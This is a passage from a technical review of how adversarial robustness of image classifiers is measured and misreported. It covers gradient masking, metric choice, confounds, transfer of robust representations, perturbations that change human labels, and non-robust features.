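Adversarial training gives the most robust network at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but the least robust of the four defended networks at 8/255. A paper that tested only one of these budgets could have concluded that adversarial training was the best or the worst of the four defenses, depending on which it chose.

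A curve can also drop sharply just past the budget used in training. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that an MNIST network trained with PGD at 0.3 had 92% accuracy at that budget and 7% at 0.4. Binary-ABS, a network by Schott and colleagues, had 77% accuracy at 0.3 and 60% at 0.4, though under a different version of PGD. When the attacker could change any 25 pixels by any amount, the PGD-trained network had 0% accuracy and Binary-ABS had 63%.

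The choice of norm can reverse which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose one classifier uses a single input, which is +0.5 for threes and −0.5 for sevens. Another adds up 100 inputs, each of which is +0.2 for threes and −0.2 for sevens. Flipping the first classifier's decision takes a change of just over 0.5 under either norm. Flipping the second's takes a change of just over 0.2 to every input, which has an L∞ norm of about 0.2 and an L2 norm of about 0.2 × √100 = 2. The single-input classifier is 2.5 times as robust under L∞, and the 100-input classifier is four times as robust under L2.

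### Ratios and differences

Suppose a compressed network labels 15% of the test images correctly under an attack, and an ordinary network labels 1% correctly under the same attack. The compressed network's accuracy is fifteen times higher, but it still fails on 85% of the images, compared with 99% for the ordinary one, so compression has removed only about a seventh of the failures.

The ratio is also unstable. With 1,000 test images, the ordinary network's 1% is ten images. If a few more restarts broke five of them, the improvement would double to thirtyfold without any change in the compressed network, and if they broke all ten, the ratio would be undefined. Alemi and colleagues plotted a ratio of this kind for VIB on MNIST.

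Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy has a different problem, which is that it can favor a useless classifier. A classifier that answers "7" for every image has 10% accuracy on ten equally common digits. It keeps all of that accuracy at every attack budget, so it would score higher than any classifier that loses accuracy under attack. Subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy, as Ismalej and colleagues do, gives the same classifier a perfect score of zero. Their FGSM-trained networks had unstable clean accuracy at large budgets, so part of the small loss reported for these networks in the first table may reflect lower clean accuracy. Reporting clean and robust accuracy side by side avoids these problems.

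### Trends across compression strengths

Several papers train networks at a range of compression strengths and find that robust accuracy rises smoothly with compression. Such an orderly pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Compression may cause the robustness, but gradient masking could produce the same pattern if it also grows with compression.

Suppose four networks with increasing compression all have a true robust accuracy of zero. The loss gets flatter from one network to the next, so a single run of PGD misses the adversarial examples for 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of the images. Measured robust accuracy therefore rises with compression, from 5% to 50%. Training more networks from new random seeds would reproduce the trend, because the attack would fail in the same way.

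More restarts might expose the problem, but not if the attack fails on the same images in every run. Finding adversarial versions of those images then requires a different loss or a gradient-free attack.

CEB networks could well show this pattern, since a stronger penalty may flatten the loss further. Korshunova and colleagues think checking for masking is especially important when comparing different types of model, such as bottleneck and adversarially trained networks, because the same attack may work much better on one type than the other.

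To test a trend, researchers should run the strongest attack on the network at every compression strength, including no compression. If robust accuracy drops most where compression is strongest, masking probably accounts for much of the original slope.

### What to hold fixed

Even a correctly measured gain may come from something other than the representation objective. The main alternatives are these:

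| Difference between networks | How it can affect the curve | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy cannot exceed it | Compare networks with similar clean accuracy, or vary the strength of every method |
| Normalisation layers | Removing batch normalisation helped CEB and, slightly, the ordinary network | Use the same layers in both networks |
| Augmentation | More varied training images reduce overfitting | Use the same image alterations |
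| Training length | An overfitted network can be so confident that its gradients vanish | Use the same schedule and the same rule for choosing the final weights |
| Random seed | Networks with the same settings can differ by many points | Train several of each and report the spread |
| Tuning effort | The best of many attempts is partly luck | Give the baseline as many attempts |

The effect of tuning can be as large as the gains many papers report. Suppose 25 settings of a new method are equally good, and random variation between training runs has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 25 results will be about 4 points above the average, an advantage that a baseline trained once doesn't get.

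Choosing a setting with one set of runs and measuring it with another removes this bias. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, a study of how well networks adapt to new tasks, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) chose the adversarial training budget using one set of random seeds, then reported averages over ten new ones.

### Evidence that robust networks have better representations

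Adversarially trained networks provide a better test of what real robustness implies, since their robust accuracy survives strong attacks. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared a ResNet-50 trained with L2 attacks to an ordinary one on ImageNet photographs. They used the output of the second-to-last layer as the representation, R(x). Starting from one image, x₁, they used gradient descent to find a change δ that would give it the representation of an unrelated image, x₂:

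minimise over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

With the ordinary network, the result had nearly the same representation as x₂ but usually still looked like x₁. With the robust network, the result came to resemble x₂, even when x₂ belonged to a class absent from the training data.

Much of this evidence consists of pictures, but Engstrom and colleagues also measured how closely they could match the representation of x₂ while staying near x₁. A small change to x₁ was enough for a close match in the ordinary network, but the robust network required changes much larger than the training budget. Adversarial training had therefore affected the representation beyond the immediate surroundings of each image.

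These results are evidence against the idea that robustness comes from keeping little information about the input, because the robust representation held enough detail to recover a recognisable image.

Salman and colleagues tested whether robust representations are also more useful. They took ImageNet networks trained with and without L2 attacks and applied them to 12 other classification tasks. In one version they froze the encoder and trained only a linear layer, and in the other they fine-tuned the whole network. The table gives clean accuracy on five of the tasks, with the robust network first.

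| Task | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5%, 81.3% | 98.7%, 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2%, 60.1% | 89.2%, 86.2% |
| Aircraft | 44.2%, 38.5% | 86.3%, 86.2% |
| Food | 69.3%, 65.7% | 89.1%, 88.6% |
| Flowers | 92.1%, 91.8% | 96.9%, 97.1% |

With frozen encoders, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 tasks, by a median of 2.7 points. Fine-tuning reduced the largest advantage to 3 points. The robust networks made these gains despite being less accurate on ImageNet. One robust network with 66.1% ImageNet accuracy reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, while an ordinary one with 77.3% on ImageNet reached 97.5%. Robust networks also transferred better than networks trained to ignore texture, an invariance the designer chose in advance.

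More robustness did not always improve transfer, though. The best training budgets were 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but on the other tasks budgets about ten times smaller tended to work better. Salman and colleagues suggest that large budgets make a network ignore fine detail, and that this does little harm on CIFAR, whose images are small and have to be enlarged. When they shrank the images from the other tasks to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, large budgets worked well there too. So for most tasks at full resolution, the network with the highest robustness curve would not have the most useful representation.

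### When the correct label changes

Robust accuracy counts a prediction on a perturbed image as correct if it matches the label of the original image. This makes sense only if the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST by looking for small changes that alter which digit people see. These changes are a bounded version of the invariance-based examples of Jacobsen and colleagues.

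For each of 100 test digits, their automated method rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits and picked the one closest to the original. It then moved the original towards that image as far as the budget allowed, without using any of the classifiers under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, 21% of the automated changes and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.4, 37% of the automated changes and 88% of the handmade ones did. Another automated attack, which could change each pixel by any amount and typically changed about 25 pixels, succeeded on 55% of the images.

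The next table shows how often each network gave the new label that people chose, for the successful automated changes only.

| Network | L∞ budget 0.3 | L∞ budget 0.4 | About 25 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| PGD training, L∞ budget 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| PGD training, L2 budget 2 | 5% | 19% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% | 47% |

The percentages come from only about 21, 37 and 55 images, but every robust network did worse than the undefended one in every column. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with L∞ budgets up to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network.

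A provably robust network can still have this problem. One published network had a certified robust accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that budget, it kept the original label on 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even after the digit has changed.

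These results imply an upper limit for a good MNIST curve. A classifier that always agreed with people would be marked wrong whenever a change altered the label people gave the digit. On the handmade images, its robust accuracy could be at most 74% at a budget of 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. Adversarially trained networks often score 88% to 94% at 0.3. The limit is rough because it is based on only 50 images, but scores that high probably come partly from ignoring real changes to the digit.

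Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict MNIST labels and are very hard to change, but don't define the digit. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network.

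The effect may be weaker at the usual budgets for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images, but the standard budget is 8/255. They also point out that their results concern the final labels and imply nothing about earlier layers. The two findings are compatible because Engstrom and colleagues studied the second-to-last layer. A network can capture what people see in its representation and still give the wrong label.

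### Predictive features that are easy to change

A network can also be easy to attack because it has learned something true about the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation within the budget. To show that such features exist in CIFAR-10, they proceeded as follows:

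1. Choose a wrong label for each training image.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that an ordinary network gives it that label.
3. Train a new network on the perturbed images with the wrong labels.
4. Test the new network on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

The training images look mislabelled to a person, but the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when the wrong labels were random. When all images in a class had the same wrong label, learning from the visible content would have led to wrong answers, yet accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary images.

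A representation that uses these patterns is fragile, but it can still hold a lot of information about the label, like the fragile code in the earlier two-input example. A representation may therefore have a low robustness curve and still predict labels very well.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are outside ordinary supervised training. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones, then trained contrastive encoders on each. Encoders trained on the robust version reached 79% of the accuracy obtained with the original images, and those trained on the non-robust version reached 43%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 78% and 7%. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training than to generally useful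 features.

Li and colleagues also found that the robust features did not reliably produce robust networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), gives figures for an ordinary network trained on a robust version of CIFAR-10. Under 100-step PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. At 3/255, its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on the robust version had learned non-robust features even from images designed to exclude them.

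They also developed a way to tell whether an attack changes features of the data or exploits a quirk of one network. They trained four more copies of the network from different random seeds and checked whether the adversarial image changed the copies' predictions too. If it did, the attack had probably altered a feature that networks trained this way reliably learn.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly, can raise the robustness curve without making the features more robust. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255, and from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255, by removing quirks of the individual network. But the average L∞ change needed to alter the shared features was 0.013 with or without it, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

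Vulnerability may also depend on how a network stores its features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that a major cause of vulnerability is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Changing the amount of superposition changed robustness in toy models, and adversarial training changed superposition in both the toy models and a ResNet-18. If this proposal is right, two networks could use the same features and still have very different robustness curves.

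### What a sound claim reports

A claim that an objective improves robustness by improving the representation should come with the following:

- Baselines that differ only in the objective, including the same network with the objective's weight set to zero and an adversarially trained network. Each should get the same tuning effort.
- Clean and robust accuracy for every network, as plain percentages over a range of budgets, with the norm and pixel scale.
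- Several seeds per setting, with the spread of results and the number of runs that collapsed. The runs used to choose a setting should not supply the final figures.
- The full attack settings, with evidence that more steps, more restarts and other losses no longer lower accuracy. For noisy encoders, the report should also give the number of draws per gradient and the prediction method.
- The masking checks, including a gradient-free attack and a test at a budget where accuracy must fall to chance. These should cover every network in the comparison.
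- A test of the representation that does not depend on the attack.

One such test is transfer, which should be measured with both frozen and fine-tuned encoders because the advantage of robust networks was much larger with frozen ones. Another is agreement with human labels on altered images, which matters most when the perturbation budget is large enough to change what an image shows. Retraining copies of the network, as Crawford and colleagues did, can show whether the features themselves have become harder to change.
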